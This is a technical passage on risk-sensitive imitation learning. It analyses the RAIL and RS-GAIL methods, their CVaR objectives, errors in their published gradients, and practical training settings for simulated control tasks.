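where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This uses the learner's tail runs only, and the size of the excess no longer matters. Lacotte and colleagues prove it for the case in which ν is the VaR of the scores and that value is unique. Adding the GAIL term gives each learner run outside the tail a weight of 1 and each tail run a weight of 1 + λ/α. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a tail run counts six times. In a batch of 50, the five tail runs supply 30 of the 75 units of learner weight, or 40%. Every demonstrator run keeps a weight of 1.

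The gradient for ν needs only a count:

1 − P(S(τ) ≥ ν)/α.

If 25 of 100 runs score above ν and α = 0.1, the gradient is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so descent raises ν. If only five runs score above ν, the gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so ν falls. ν settles at the VaR of the scores. The pseudocode omits the factor λ from this gradient, which affects only how fast ν moves.

If ν moves too slowly, RAIL's tail term may have no effect. Santara and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.01 for ν but no starting value. With c(D) = log D, γ = 0.99 and D near 0.5, a long run scores about −69. If ν starts at 0, no run exceeds it, so the tail term gives the policy and the discriminator no gradient. The threshold then falls by 0.01 per iteration and reaches only −5 after 500 iterations, the number used for Hopper. If ν starts far below all the scores, every run counts as part of the tail, and the penalty lowers the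 mean score instead. A different c or a good starting value would avoid this, and nothing in the paper suggests that it happened in the experiments. Lacotte and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating VaR afresh from each batch.

### The error in the published discriminator gradient

Santara and colleagues derive a different discriminator gradient in their appendix. They apply the chain rule in two parts, first differentiating the trajectory score with respect to c and then c with respect to D. For the first part (Eq. A.3) they obtain

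1 + γ + γ² + … = (1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ),

where L is the length of the run. This treats the step cost as one number that repeats at every step. But the discriminator assigns a different cost to each state-action pair, and each of those costs responds differently to a change in the weights. Lacotte and colleagues pointed out that the result is a scalar, which "does not seem to be correct", and used a corrected gradient when they implemented RAIL for their own comparison.

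A two-step run shows the difference. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose that raising one discriminator weight changes the first step's cost at a rate of 2 and the second step's at a rate of −1. The correct gradient is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. The published formula gives 1.9 times the gradient of c, without specifying which step's gradient to use. Using the first step gives 3.8, and using the second gives −1.9, which has the wrong sign. The factor 1.9 is the same for every two-step run, so it doesn't show which state-action pairs made the run costly. The formula is right only if the cost has the same gradient at every step.

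The appendix's gradients for the policy and for ν are correct and do not depend on A.3. Even with a faulty discriminator update, the policy would still lower the tail of whatever scores the discriminator produced, but the discriminator would not have learned properly from the tail runs.

It is unclear whether the public code has the same error. Santara and Naik write in its README that the code builds on OpenAI's GAIL implementation and requires Theano, which can differentiate a loss automatically. Code that defines the tail term as a loss and lets Theano differentiate it would never use A.3. But they do not explain in the README how the code computes this gradient, and Lacotte and colleagues object to the equation in the paper. The two-page conference version by Santara and colleagues gives the objective without gradients, so it neither repeats nor corrects the error.

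Anyone who reuses the code can check the gradient it computes for the tail term with a finite-difference test. With a batch of runs and ν held fixed, they can change one discriminator weight slightly, divide the resulting change in the tail term by the change in the weight, and compare the result with the code's gradient for that weight. The test should avoid batches in which a run scores almost exactly ν, because the tail term has a kink there.

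### When the tail is the whole distribution

Santara and colleagues write that RAIL becomes GAIL in the risk-neutral case, when the tail fraction is 1. The tail term is then λ times the mean score, λ E_π[log D]. But GAIL already contains E_π[log D], so the sum is

(1 + λ) E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))] − H(π).

The learner's term has a weight of 1 + λ and the demonstrator's has a weight of 1, so the objective equals GAIL's only if λ is 0. This weighting is the same as counting each learner example 1 + λ times when training the discriminator. When the two occupancy measures match, the best discriminator outputs (1 + λ)/(2 + λ) everywhere, which is 0.6 at λ = 0.5 instead of GAIL's 0.5.

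Exact matching still minimises this objective if we ignore the entropy term and assume that all runs have the same length. If the discriminator outputs that constant everywhere, the objective has the same value for every policy, so no policy can push the maximum over discriminators below that value. A policy that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure attains this bound, because the constant is then the best discriminator. At smaller tail fractions, a discriminator that scores some runs higher than others can give a higher objective value than the constant, even against an exact match, so RAIL's optimum need not be the demonstrator's policy.

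Lacotte and colleagues restate RAIL as 1 + λ times a Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learner's distorted occupancy measure and the demonstrator's ordinary one. This form requires the factor 1 + λ on both the learner's and the demonstrator's terms, but the objective of Santara and colleagues has it only on the learner's. With the factor on both terms, RAIL does reduce to GAIL at a tail fraction of 1, apart from a weaker entropy term.

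RAIL differs from plain GAIL in its focus on the tail and, because of the extra weight, in its balance between learner and demonstrator examples. Comparing the two therefore can't isolate the effect of the tail focus. Running RAIL with the same λ and a tail fraction of 1 gives a baseline that differs only in that focus.

### The discriminator's score and the real cost

How much lowering the tail of the discriminator's score also lowers the tail of the real cost depends on the task. The score measures how much more often the learner visits a state-action pair than the demonstrator does. It agrees with the real cost when the demonstrator avoids costly situations and the learner's bad runs spend many steps in them. A fall that ends a Hopper run early is a favourable case, because the run loses reward and also scores high, since c(D) = log D is negative and a short run adds up fewer terms. In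 a parking task, where finishing early is good, the high scores of short runs would put the best runs in the tail.

The score is less sensitive to a brief disaster. Suppose every run has 100 steps, without discounting, and D is 0.5 on ordinary steps. In one run a robot hits a person, and the discriminator gives that step D = 0.9, which raises the run's score by 0.59. In another run the robot walks slightly oddly for ten steps, each with D = 0.55, which raises the score by 0.95, so the harmless run ranks as worse. However severe the collision, a single step can add at most 0.69 to the score, because log D cannot exceed 0.

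The two also differ when the demonstrator itself takes risks. If the demonstrator often drives fast on a wet road and the learner copies it, the discriminator is unlikely to give those steps high scores, even if they cause most of the high-cost accidents. If costs vary at random after the same state and action, a discriminator that receives only the state and action cannot distinguish a high-cost outcome from a low-cost one unless later states reveal the difference.

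The score also changes during training as the discriminator is updated. A falling tail term can therefore mean that the policy has improved, or that the latest discriminator is worse at telling the learner's runs from the expert's. On all five tasks that Santara and colleagues tested, policies trained with RAIL had lower tails than GAIL's when measured by the simulator's own cost. However, this comparison does not show that the score picked out the runs with the highest simulator cost.

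If a task cost, or a substitute such as collisions, is available for evaluation, the agreement can be measured directly by ranking the same 200 runs by score and by cost, then counting how many of the worst 20 in one ranking are also among the worst 20 in the other. Unrelated rankings would share about two. The test should use discriminators saved at several points in training, since the final one may barely separate the runs. If the overlap stays close to two, raising λ will only penalise the wrong runs more heavily.

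## Matching the demonstrator's tail with RS-GAIL

RAIL lowers the learner's tail risk regardless of the demonstrator's. RS-GAIL, which Lacotte and colleagues published at the Artificial Intelligence and Statistics conference in 2019, instead trains the learner to minimize its mean cost while keeping its CVaR no higher than the demonstrator's. Both the mean cost and the CVaR depend on an unknown cost function, so the derivation has to replace that function with something a discriminator can learn.

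### From a constraint to a training objective

Let E_π and CVaR_π be the mean and CVaR of the learner's trajectory cost C, and E_E and CVaR_E the same for the demonstrator. The starting problem is

min over π: E_π[C], subject to CVaR_π[C] ≤ CVaR_E[C].

A Lagrangian replaces the constraint with a penalty of adjustable weight λ:

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0: E_π[C] − E_E[C] + λ (CVaR_π[C] − CVaR_E[C]).

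This step is exact because the maximum over λ enforces the constraint. If the learner's CVaR is too high, the objective grows without bound as λ increases, which rules that policy out. If the learner's CVaR is low enough, the maximum is at λ = 0 and only the difference in means remains. Subtracting the demonstrator's mean changes the value but not the best policy. Lacotte and colleagues treat the demonstrator as a solution, which assumes that no policy with an equally low CVaR has a lower mean.

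Next, the unknown cost gives way to the worst case over all step costs f, where C_f is the trajectory cost under f:

min over π, max over f and λ ≥ 0: E_π[C_f] − E_E[C_f] + λ (CVaR_π[C_f] − CVaR_E[C_f]).

This is a stricter problem. A policy that scores zero has a mean and a CVaR no higher than the demonstrator's under every cost, including the real one. But the learner can no longer aim for a lower mean than the demonstrator's, because any policy with a lower mean under f has a higher mean under −f.

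With no limit on f, the CVaR term is redundant for a stationary Markov demonstrator. If the learner's and demonstrator's occupancy measures differ at any state-action pair, a large enough cost on that pair makes the difference in mean cost arbitrarily large. Only a policy that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly has a finite score, and because the demonstrator is stationary and Markov, that policy also has the same tail. The CVaR term matters when limited data, a limited network or a restriction on f makes the match imperfect.

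Lazzati and Metelli restate the problem with rewards between 0 and 1, which keeps the difference in means finite. They treat the tail as a hard constraint, so the penalty is infinite if any reward function gives the learner a worse CVaR than the demonstrator. A learner trained on finite data would almost always violate this constraint for some reward function.

Lacotte and colleagues then change the order of optimisation, so that λ is chosen first and the policy second:

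max over λ ≥ 0, min over π, max over f: the same expression.

A maximum of minima can never exceed the corresponding minimum of maxima, so this step is in general a relaxation. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) notes that Lagrangian relaxation usually gives only an approximate solution, and that earlier work with CVaR constraints on whole-run returns showed no meaningful relation between the relaxed problem and the original. The paper's own method has an exact relaxation, but it applies CVaR to single-step rewards, weighted by how often the policy collects them. It also needs a policy that satisfies every constraint by some margin. No policy can do this in RS-GAIL, because under f = 0 every policy has a CVaR of zero.

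At this stage, however, the swap costs nothing if the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. That policy scores zero at every λ, and no policy can score less because f = 0 is always available. Both orders therefore have the value zero. This argument fails once the objective includes entropy, which the final step adds together with a penalty ψ(f) on candidate costs:

max over λ ≥ 0, min over π: −H(π) + L_λ(π), where

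L_λ(π) = max over f: { E_π[C_f] − E_E[C_f] + λ (CVaR_π[C_f] − CVaR_E[C_f]) − ψ(f) }.

The entropy term H(π) favours more random policies, so the best policy may no longer be the demonstrator's. The regulariser ψ prevents overfitting to a finite set of demonstrations, but it also limits the costs for which the worst-case guarantee holds. When λ = 0, the CVaR terms disappear and the objective is the same as GAIL's.

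### Comparing two sets of occupancy measures

In GAIL, maximising over costs quantifies the gap between two occupancy measures. The RS-GAIL counterpart, Theorem 1 of Lacotte and colleagues, compares two sets.

The sets come from the dual form of CVaR, in which an adversary multiplies the probability of each trajectory by a weight ζ(τ) between 0 and 1/α. Combining the mean with λ times CVaR, and dividing by 1 + λ, gives each trajectory the weight

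ξ(τ) = (1 + λ ζ(τ)) / (1 + λ).

With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, this weight lies between 2/3 and 4. The adversary can make a run up to four times as likely, but cannot reduce its probability by more than a third. Each permitted reweighting gives one distorted occupancy measure. Let D_π be the set of all those that the learner's policy can produce, and D_E the demonstrator's set. Theorem 1 then states that

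L_λ(π) = max over d in D_π, min over d′ in D_E: ψ*((1 + λ)(d − d′)).

The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ:

ψ*(x) = max over f: { Σ_(s,a) x(s, a) f(s, a) − ψ(f) }.

It turns the penalty ψ on costs into a measure of the gap between the two visitation measures. For example, if ψ allows only costs between −1 and 1, the gap is the sum of the absolute differences between the two measures, which is twice their total variation distance.

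To prove the theorem, one writes the learner's and the demonstrator's combinations of mean and CVaR as maxima over reweightings. The demonstrator's combination is subtracted, so its maximum becomes a minimum. A minimax theorem then allows the maximum over f to move inside that minimum, because the expression is linear in the reweighting and, when ψ is convex, concave in f. The inner maximum over f is ψ* by definition.

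The objective in the theorem compares the worst element of the learner's set with the closest element of the demonstrator's. When ψ* is a distance, the objective is zero if the demonstrator's set contains the learner's. The learner's set can be smaller, which fits the original requirement that the learner's CVaR be no higher than the demonstrator's.

RS-GAIL can give an imitator a perfect score even when its distribution of total cost differs from the demonstrator's. Consider the two pooled drivers described earlier, whose imitator chooses at random at both steps. Suppose both choices occur in the same state, the state does not include the step number, and costs are not discounted. At α = 0.5, the imitator's CVaR is then no higher than the pooled drivers' under any cost function, and their means are equal, so the imitator gets a perfect score.

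In other cases, RS-GAIL can detect a difference that GAIL misses. For example, the earlier demonstrator, which offsets its first cost with its second, has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.25, while the Markov policy with the same occupancy measure has a CVaR of 2. If f can equal the task's cost, RS-GAIL's objective for that policy is at least λ × (2 − 1), or 0.5 at λ = 0.5. If f can also equal the negative of that cost, no Markov policy can bring the objective below 0.5, so the learner cannot remove the mismatch even though the discriminator can detect it.

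### The Jensen-Shannon version

For the Jensen-Shannon version, Lacotte and colleagues adapt GAIL's regulariser so that the unknown cost becomes a discriminator D. The learner's trajectory score S(τ) is the same as in RAIL with c(D) = log D. The demonstrator's runs have a different score:

S_E(τ) = −log(1 − D(s₀, a₀)) − γ log(1 − D(s₁, a₁)) − …

Theorem 2 gives the objective for a fixed λ, apart from entropy:

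L_λ(π) = max over D: { E_π[S] + λ CVaR_π[S] − E_E[S_E] − λ CVaR_E[S_E] }.

Without the two CVaR terms, this is GAIL's objective. Both scores rise with D, so the demonstrator's tail contains the demonstrations that the discriminator rates as most like the learner's runs. These are not necessarily the demonstrations with the highest real cost.

Solving for the best D, as in GAIL, gives

(1 + λ) × [max over d in D_π, min over d′ in D_E: JS(d, d′) − log 4],

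where JS is the sum of two KL terms used earlier and each occupancy measure is scaled to sum to 1. Lacotte and colleagues omit the log 4 from the main statement of this result, although it appears in their proof. The omission is harmless at a fixed λ but affects any attempt to optimise λ.

### The Wasserstein version

The Wasserstein version allows only 1-Lipschitz costs and gives them no further penalty. Learner and demonstrator have the same trajectory score, C_f, and the objective is

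max over 1-Lipschitz f: { E_π[C_f] + λ CVaR_π[C_f] − E_E[C_f] − λ CVaR_E[C_f] }.

This equals 1 + λ times the Wasserstein distance between the worst learner element and the closest demonstrator element. It directly penalises the tail gap described by Theorem 3. Clipping the network's weights, as Lacotte and colleagues do, only approximates the Lipschitz condition and can leave a small network unable to represent a useful cost function.

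### Whether the regulariser is convex

Lacotte and colleagues state in their Lemma 3 that the Jensen-Shannon regulariser is convex. In the proof they describe it as a difference of convex functions, and such a difference need not be convex. Written out, with g(x) = −log(1 − eˣ) and for costs f that are negative everywhere, the regulariser is

ψ(f) = E_E[C_g(f)] + λ CVaR_E[C_g(f)] − E_E[C_f] − λ CVaR_E[C_f].

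A task with one decision shows that ψ is not convex. The demonstrator picks a common action 90% of the time and a rare action 10% of the time, with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. If f is −1 on the common action and −3 on the rare one, ψ is 2.35. Swapping the two costs gives 3.62. Halfway between these cost functions, f is −2 on both actions. A convex function could be at most 2.98 there, the average of the two values, but ψ is 3.22.

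Theorem 2 still holds because its proof, unlike a derivation through Theorem 1, does not require ψ to be convex. The last two terms of ψ cancel the demonstrator's terms in L_λ, which leaves the learner's mean and CVaR of f minus the demonstrator's mean and CVaR of g(f). Substituting f = log D then gives the objective above. The Jensen-Shannon form requires one exchange of a maximum and a minimum, which is valid after the cancellation because the expression is concave in f for any fixed pair of distorted measures.

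Ho and Ermon use a convex regulariser to prove that GAIL finds the same policy as inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning. Lacotte and colleagues start from a similar objective but do not prove the corresponding result for RS-GAIL.

The discriminator also becomes harder to optimize. For a fixed policy, GAIL's objective is concave in D, so every local maximum is global when optimizing over D directly rather than over the weights of a neural network. In both RAIL and RS-GAIL, the learner's CVaR term is a maximum over reweightings, which breaks this concavity, so gradient ascent can settle on a discriminator that is only locally optimal.

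### Choosing λ

Maximising over λ, as the formula requires, gives little guidance on how to choose it. If the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy and entropy is ignored, the lowest value over policies in the Jensen-Shannon version is −(1 + λ) log 4, up to scaling. This falls as λ rises, so the maximum is at λ = 0, which is ordinary GAIL. Under the same assumptions, the lowest value in the Wasserstein version is zero at every λ, so all choices tie. If no available policy can match the demonstrator's tail under every 1-Lipschitz cost, the Wasserstein objective instead grows without limit as λ rises.

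In practice, Lacotte and colleagues search over a small grid of λ values, which they describe as choosing among a finite number of risk profiles, though their pseudocode has no loop over λ. Their experiments use λ = 0.5 on two classical control tasks and λ = 0.05 on two simulated robots, with α = 0.3 throughout. At λ = 0.5, the adversary can multiply a run's probability by between 0.67 and 1.78. At λ = 0.05, the range is only 0.95 to 1.11, so the objective is close to GAIL's.

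A fixed λ also turns the constraint into a penalty, so a lower mean cost can offset a higher CVaR. With λ = 0.5, a learner whose CVaR is 2 above the demonstrator's scores the same as the demonstrator if its mean is 1 lower under the same cost function. Because the objective does not guarantee the original constraint, anyone who needs it has to check the learner's CVaR after training.

### The training algorithm

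Like RAIL, RS-GAIL's published algorithm alternates between discriminator and policy steps, but it makes two changes. It estimates VaR directly from each iteration's scores instead of training a threshold, and does so separately for the learner's runs and the stored demonstrations. The discriminator step then gives extra weight to the tail runs in both groups.

In the Jensen-Shannon version, the discriminator gradient is

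(1/N) Σ_j (1 + (λ/α) 1{S(τ_j) ≥ ν}) ∇_w S(τ_j) − (1/N_E) Σ_k (1 + (λ/α) 1{S_E(τ_k) ≥ ν_E}) ∇_w S_E(τ_k).

Here τ_j runs over the N learner trajectories and τ_k over the N_E demonstrations, ν and ν_E are the two VaR estimates, and w is the discriminator's weights. The Wasserstein version uses the same weights but replaces both scores with C_f.

At α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, RS-GAIL counts each of the demonstrator's tail runs six times, as RAIL does for the learner's. This raises the total weight of 50 demonstrations from 50 in RAIL to 75, the same as for 50 learner runs. Because the totals are equal, the ideal discriminator returns to 0.5 when the learner matches the demonstrator.

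The extra weight on demonstrations protects rare behaviour that the demonstrator also shows. Suppose a few demonstrations contain hard braking and the discriminator starts to associate it with the learner. Those demonstrations then move into the demonstrator's tail, where their weight of 6 pushes D back down on the braking steps. In RAIL, their weight would stay at 1.

For a given discriminator, RS-GAIL updates the policy the same way RAIL does. The demonstrator's terms do not depend on the learner's policy, so they drop out of the policy gradient. The demonstrator's tail can therefore influence the policy only through the discriminator.

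Implementers should correct one formula in the appendix. In Theorem 6, Lacotte and colleagues give a policy gradient for the combination of mean and CVaR in the Wasserstein version, but the right-hand side contains only the CVaR part. Used as printed, it would give no learning signal from any run below VaR. The gradient that matches the algorithm's objective, leaving out entropy, is

E_π[ ∇_θ log p(τ) · (C_f(τ) + (λ/α)(C_f(τ) − ν)₊) ].

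As with RAIL, implementers should also rescore the learner's runs after the discriminator update, and estimate their VaR again before the policy step.

The gradient formulas assume that each group of scores has a unique VaR. This assumption fails at the ideal solution if all runs have the same length, because a discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere gives every run the same score. Near that solution, tiny differences between scores determine which runs count six times, so the selection of tail runs may be largely noise. Tracking how much the set of tail runs changes between iterations would reveal this.

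### RS-GAIL and RAIL compared

To compare the methods, Lacotte and colleagues rewrite RAIL in the same form. Leaving out entropy and constants, the two objectives are:

- RAIL, rewritten: (1 + λ) × max over d in D_π: JS(d, ρ_E).
- RS-GAIL: (1 + λ) × max over d in D_π, min over d′ in D_E: JS(d, d′).

RAIL reweights only the learner's runs, so a perfect copy of the demonstrator still has a positive mismatch whenever the reweighting changes how often it visits each state-action pair. RS-GAIL allows the same reweighting of the demonstrator's runs, so a perfect copy has zero mismatch.

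The rewriting gives the demonstrator's term a weight of 1 + λ instead of the 1 used by Santara and colleagues, so conclusions drawn from it need checking against the original.

### A rare action

A task with one decision illustrates the difference. The demonstrator takes a rare action in 10% of runs and a common action in the rest. Let q be how often the learner takes the rare action, with α = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and no entropy term. The figures below are calculated directly from the formulas and appear in neither paper.

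Reweighting can lower the frequency of the rare action to q/1.5. It can raise it to 4q if q is at most 10%, and to (q + 0.5)/1.5 above that. The demonstrator's own range is thus 6.7% to 40%. The last three columns give each method's mismatch, with zero as a perfect score:

| Learner's frequency q | Range after reweighting | GAIL | RS-GAIL | RAIL, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3% to 8% | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.059 |
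| 5% | 3.3% to 20% | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 6.7% to 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.190 |
| 20% | 13.3% to 46.7% | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.264 |

RS-GAIL reaches its minimum at 10%, the demonstrator's own frequency. The learner's range fits inside the demonstrator's only at 10%, because both ends of its range rise with q.

The rewritten RAIL objective reaches its minimum when the learner takes the rare action about 4.9% of the time. If the learner copies the demonstrator exactly, its rare action can be reweighted to 40%, which RAIL compares with the demonstrator's unweighted 10%. Halving the learner's frequency lowers the top of the reweighted range to about 20%. Below 4.9%, the bottom of the range is too far from 10% and the mismatch rises again. With the original weight of 1 on the demonstrator's term, the minimum is at about 5.0%, so the discrepancy in the rewriting does not explain the result.

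RAIL halves the action's frequency because the action is rare, whatever its consequences. If the action is a hazard that costs 10 more than the common action, halving its frequency lowers the mean cost by about 0.5, an improvement on the demonstrator. If it is a rescue that costs 10 less, the same change raises the mean cost by about 0.5. Neither objective contains the real cost, so RAIL makes the same change in both cases. Lazzati and Metelli summarise RAIL as matching the mean while optimising CVaR, but in this example its best policy does not match the mean. An action that the demonstrator takes half the time would stay at 50%, since reweighting can then move its frequency equally far in both directions.

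RAIL's minimum is also awkward to train towards. At 4.9%, two different discriminators are equally good. One outputs D ≈ 0.25 for the rare action, which encourages it, while the other outputs D ≈ 0.66, which discourages it. Training could alternate between these discriminators.

RS-GAIL does worse than GAIL in the last row of the table, where it gives a smaller penalty to a learner that doubles the frequency of the rare action. At a frequency of 10%, all of the worst tenth of runs already contain the action, so taking it more often cannot make that tail worse.

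When the demonstrator's action is rarer than α, the extra weight does take effect, but only if the learner takes the action more often than the demonstrator. Suppose that the demonstrator takes the action in 2% of runs and that the two actions are a distance of 1 apart. In the Wasserstein version, a learner that takes it in 5% of runs has a mismatch of 0.18, six times the 0.03 under GAIL. A learner that takes it in only 1% has a mismatch of 0.01 under both methods. RS-GAIL therefore penalizes additional hazards much more strongly than GAIL, but penalizes the omission of a rare rescue no more strongly. In a longer task, the omission may still show up in the mismatch later if it leads to crashes or other states that the demonstrator visits less often.

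## Setting up and training a tail-sensitive imitator

The rare-action example used exact frequencies. In practice, both methods estimate the learner's tail from a batch of runs, and RS-GAIL also estimates the demonstrator's tail from the recordings. The main training settings determine how many runs go into those estimates and how strongly each one affects the networks.

### Tail fraction and risk weight

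Santara and colleagues trained with α = 0.1 and Lacotte and colleagues with α = 0.3. Neither paper gives a reason for its value. A sensible choice depends on how rare the failures of interest are and how many runs can be collected. A crash that happens in 1% of runs makes up a tenth of the tail at α = 0.1, but only a thirtieth at α = 0.3. A smaller α therefore concentrates training more on the crash, but it requires larger batches. To keep 30 runs in the tail, a batch needs 100 runs at α = 0.3, 300 at α = 0.1 and 3,000 at α = 0.01.

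The risk weight λ has to be chosen together with α, because the discriminator counts each of the learner's tail runs 1 + λ/α times. At λ = 0.5, lowering α from 0.3 to 0.1 raises that count from 2.7 to 6. The table gives the two papers' settings. Walker and HalfCheetah are simulated two-legged robots, CartPole is a pole balanced on a moving cart, and Pendulum is a swinging rod that the controller must hold upright.

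| Experiment | α | λ | Weight of a learner tail run | Demonstrations | α × demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIL, Reacher | 0.1 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 18 | 1.8 |
| RAIL, Walker | 0.1 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| RAIL, Hopper and HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6 | 25 | 2.5 |
| RAIL, Humanoid | 0.1 | 0.75 | 8.5 | 240 | 24 |
| RS-GAIL, CartPole and Pendulum | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 100 | 30 |
| RS-GAIL, Hopper and Walker | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 100 | 30 |

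Both papers use Hopper, but a tail run has a weight of 6 in one set of experiments and 1.2 in the other. It may be easier to pick the weight w first and then set λ = α(w − 1). For example, a weight of 3 at α = 0.1 requires λ = 0.2.

Santara and colleagues chose λ for each task with a coarse search but do not give their criterion. Anyone repeating the search needs a measure of failure other than the discriminator's score, because changing λ also changes the discriminator.

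### Demonstrations and batch size

RAIL's objective uses the demonstrations only through an average, so it doesn't require identifying which of them are in the demonstrator's tail. This helps because 25 demonstrations would contain only two or three tail runs at α = 0.1. RS-GAIL does require identifying the tail runs, because its objective subtracts the demonstrator's CVaR.

With 25 demonstrations, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, each demonstration in the tail would account for 16% of the demonstrator's total weight in RS-GAIL. In the CartPole experiment, with 100 demonstrations and α = 0.3, each accounts for 1.8%. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 demonstrations, which puts 30 in the tail, because methods that optimise a tail need more samples than methods that optimise a mean.

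Errors in the demonstrator's tail also last longer than errors in the learner's, because the demonstrations stay the same throughout training while the learner produces new runs at every iteration. An unusual batch of learner runs affects only one update. The discriminator can, however, change which demonstrations count as the tail.

A small sample also tends to give too low a CVaR, because the estimate minimises over the threshold ν on the same runs that it averages. For scores from a standard normal distribution, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 1.75, but the estimate averages about 1.65 with 25 runs and 1.73 with 100. With a fixed discriminator, a perfect copy of the demonstrator would therefore look slightly riskier than the demonstrator if the learner's batch had 100 runs and the data set had 25. Using the same number of runs from each removes this difference.

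RS-GAIL needs complete demonstrations because it adds up scores over each run. GAIL and RAIL can use a data set that keeps only some of the state-action pairs.

Lacotte and colleagues sampled 100 learner runs per iteration for every method, which puts 30 in the tail. Santara and colleagues give no batch size but say they used GAIL's settings for everything outside the CVaR term. Implementers should check whether their code counts a batch in runs or time steps. A batch of 20,000 steps holds 400 runs when a robot falls after 50 steps, but only 20 when it stays up for 1,000. At α = 0.1, the tail would shrink from 40 runs to two as the policy improved.

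### Estimating the policy gradient

In both methods, the tail part of the policy step has the form that Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) derived for ordinary reinforcement learning in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*. The algorithm samples N runs, sorts their costs and uses the empirical VaR, ν̂, as the threshold ν. The expectation in the RAIL gradient given earlier then becomes an average over the N runs.

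Subtracting ν̂ from the cost of each tail run is essential. Tamar and colleagues show that applying an ordinary policy gradient to the worst runs alone, without this subtraction, can misestimate the CVaR gradient by any amount. In an ordinary policy gradient, adding a constant to every cost makes no difference on average, because the terms ∇ log p average to zero over all runs. These terms generally don't average to zero over the tail runs alone, so a constant left in the costs can change the gradient.

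Suppose a policy takes action A in 20% of runs, with costs spread evenly between 100 and 101, and otherwise takes action B, with costs between 99 and 100. At α = 0.1, the tail is the higher-cost half of the A runs, so VaR is 100.5 and the mean excess is 0.25. If θ is the log-odds of choosing A, each tail run has ∇ log p = 0.8, and the correct gradient is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Without subtracting VaR, it would be 0.8 × 100.75, or about 81. In a combined objective, an error that large would far outweigh the imitation term.

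The correct estimator still has some bias, because ν̂ is an estimate. Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, and that training converges to a local optimum if the batches keep growing. One schedule that satisfies their condition uses (log i)⁴ runs at iteration i, which is about 450 runs at iteration 100 and 1,500 at iteration 500. The guarantee does not cover the training by Lacotte and colleagues, because they kept the batch at 100 and because the cost function changes during adversarial imitation.

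Variance is usually the bigger problem. Only about αN runs contribute to the tail term, and one extreme run can outweigh the rest. Tamar and colleagues demonstrated the difficulty on Tetris with α = 0.01 and 200 games per iteration, which leaves two games in the tail. Their algorithm uses the better of the two as the threshold, so unless scores tie, a single game determines the whole gradient. Importance sampling, which samples more bad games and corrects for it with weights, more than doubled convergence speed.

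### Policy optimiser

For the policy step, Lacotte and colleagues tried both a CVaR version of REINFORCE, which takes a plain gradient step using the estimate above, and the extension of TRPO from Santara and colleagues' code. On CartPole and Pendulum, RAIL and the Jensen-Shannon version of RS-GAIL performed the same with either optimiser. The Wasserstein version did poorly on CartPole with REINFORCE, and no method gave good results on Hopper or Walker without the extended TRPO. Lacotte and colleagues suspect that the variance of REINFORCE caused its poor results, but they did not test this.

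TRPO is therefore the safer default. It limits the size of each step but does not make the estimate less noisy, so if two unusual runs dominate the batch, they still largely determine the step's direction.

The number of updates matters too. After a grid search, Lacotte and colleagues used one discriminator update per iteration for all three methods, with one policy update for RAIL and RS-GAIL and three for GAIL. Network sizes are also worth checking when reproducing the work. Lacotte and colleagues used two hidden layers of 32 units and describe this as the architecture of the GAIL and RAIL papers, but Santara and colleagues report hidden layers of 100 units. The Wasserstein versions used three layers of 64, 64 and 32 units.

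### Why training can stall

A CVaR gradient can vanish even when the policy is poor. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) describe one cause, a tail barrier, in which more than a fraction α of runs tie at the worst cost. The threshold ν̂ then equals that cost, so every run's excess over it is zero and the policy stops changing.

In one example, an agent can take a short or a long path through a maze. It loses one point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching the target. On the short path there is a 20% chance of meeting a guard, who takes 32 points on average. The expected loss to the guard is only 6.4 points, but it averages about 76 in the worst 5% of crossings, so the long path has the lower CVaR. A standard CVaR policy gradient failed to learn to take the long path. The agent took that path in up to half of the runs in a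 batch, but none of those runs were among the worst 5%. In most iterations, the worst runs had all wandered until the step limit and lost exactly 32 points.

Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". They prove that if a fraction β of runs tie at the worst cost, with β above α, the chance of escaping within n iterations is at most n exp(−2N(β − α)²), where N is the number of runs per batch. With N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the chance is below one in ten million even over a million iterations. Larger batches make escape less likely because ν̂ then equals the tied cost more often.

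RAIL and RS-GAIL are less likely to stall completely. Discriminator scores are continuous, so exact ties are rare unless runs are identical, and the GAIL part of the objective still uses every run. If the tail term did vanish, the policy step would become GAIL's, and the learner would keep improving without accounting for tail risk. This would be easy to miss in a plot of the mean cost.

The GAIL part also provides a signal about success that pure CVaR training lacks. If the demonstrator takes the long path, the discriminator rewards the learner for doing the same. But if the demonstrator takes the short path, the discriminator classifies visits to the long path as the learner's and scores them badly. RAIL is then unlikely to discover the safer long path, even with a good optimiser.

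### Warm start

Lacotte and colleagues trained RAIL and the Jensen-Shannon version of RS-GAIL with plain GAIL for 100 iterations before adding the tail term. They credit Tamar and colleagues with observing that such pre-training helps avoid local minima. In the Tetris experiment, the CVaR learner and the ordinary learner both started from a partly trained policy, so the comparison does not show what the warm start contributed. For the Wasserstein version of RS-GAIL, Lacotte and colleagues saw no improvement from pre-training, so they left it out and kept the total number of iterations the same. Santara and colleagues do not mention a warm start.

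A warm start with GAIL is still reasonable, because an untrained policy's worst runs mostly reflect poor performance overall, which GAIL can correct using the whole batch. In RAIL, the end of the warm start is also a good time to set the trained threshold ν to the VaR of the current scores.

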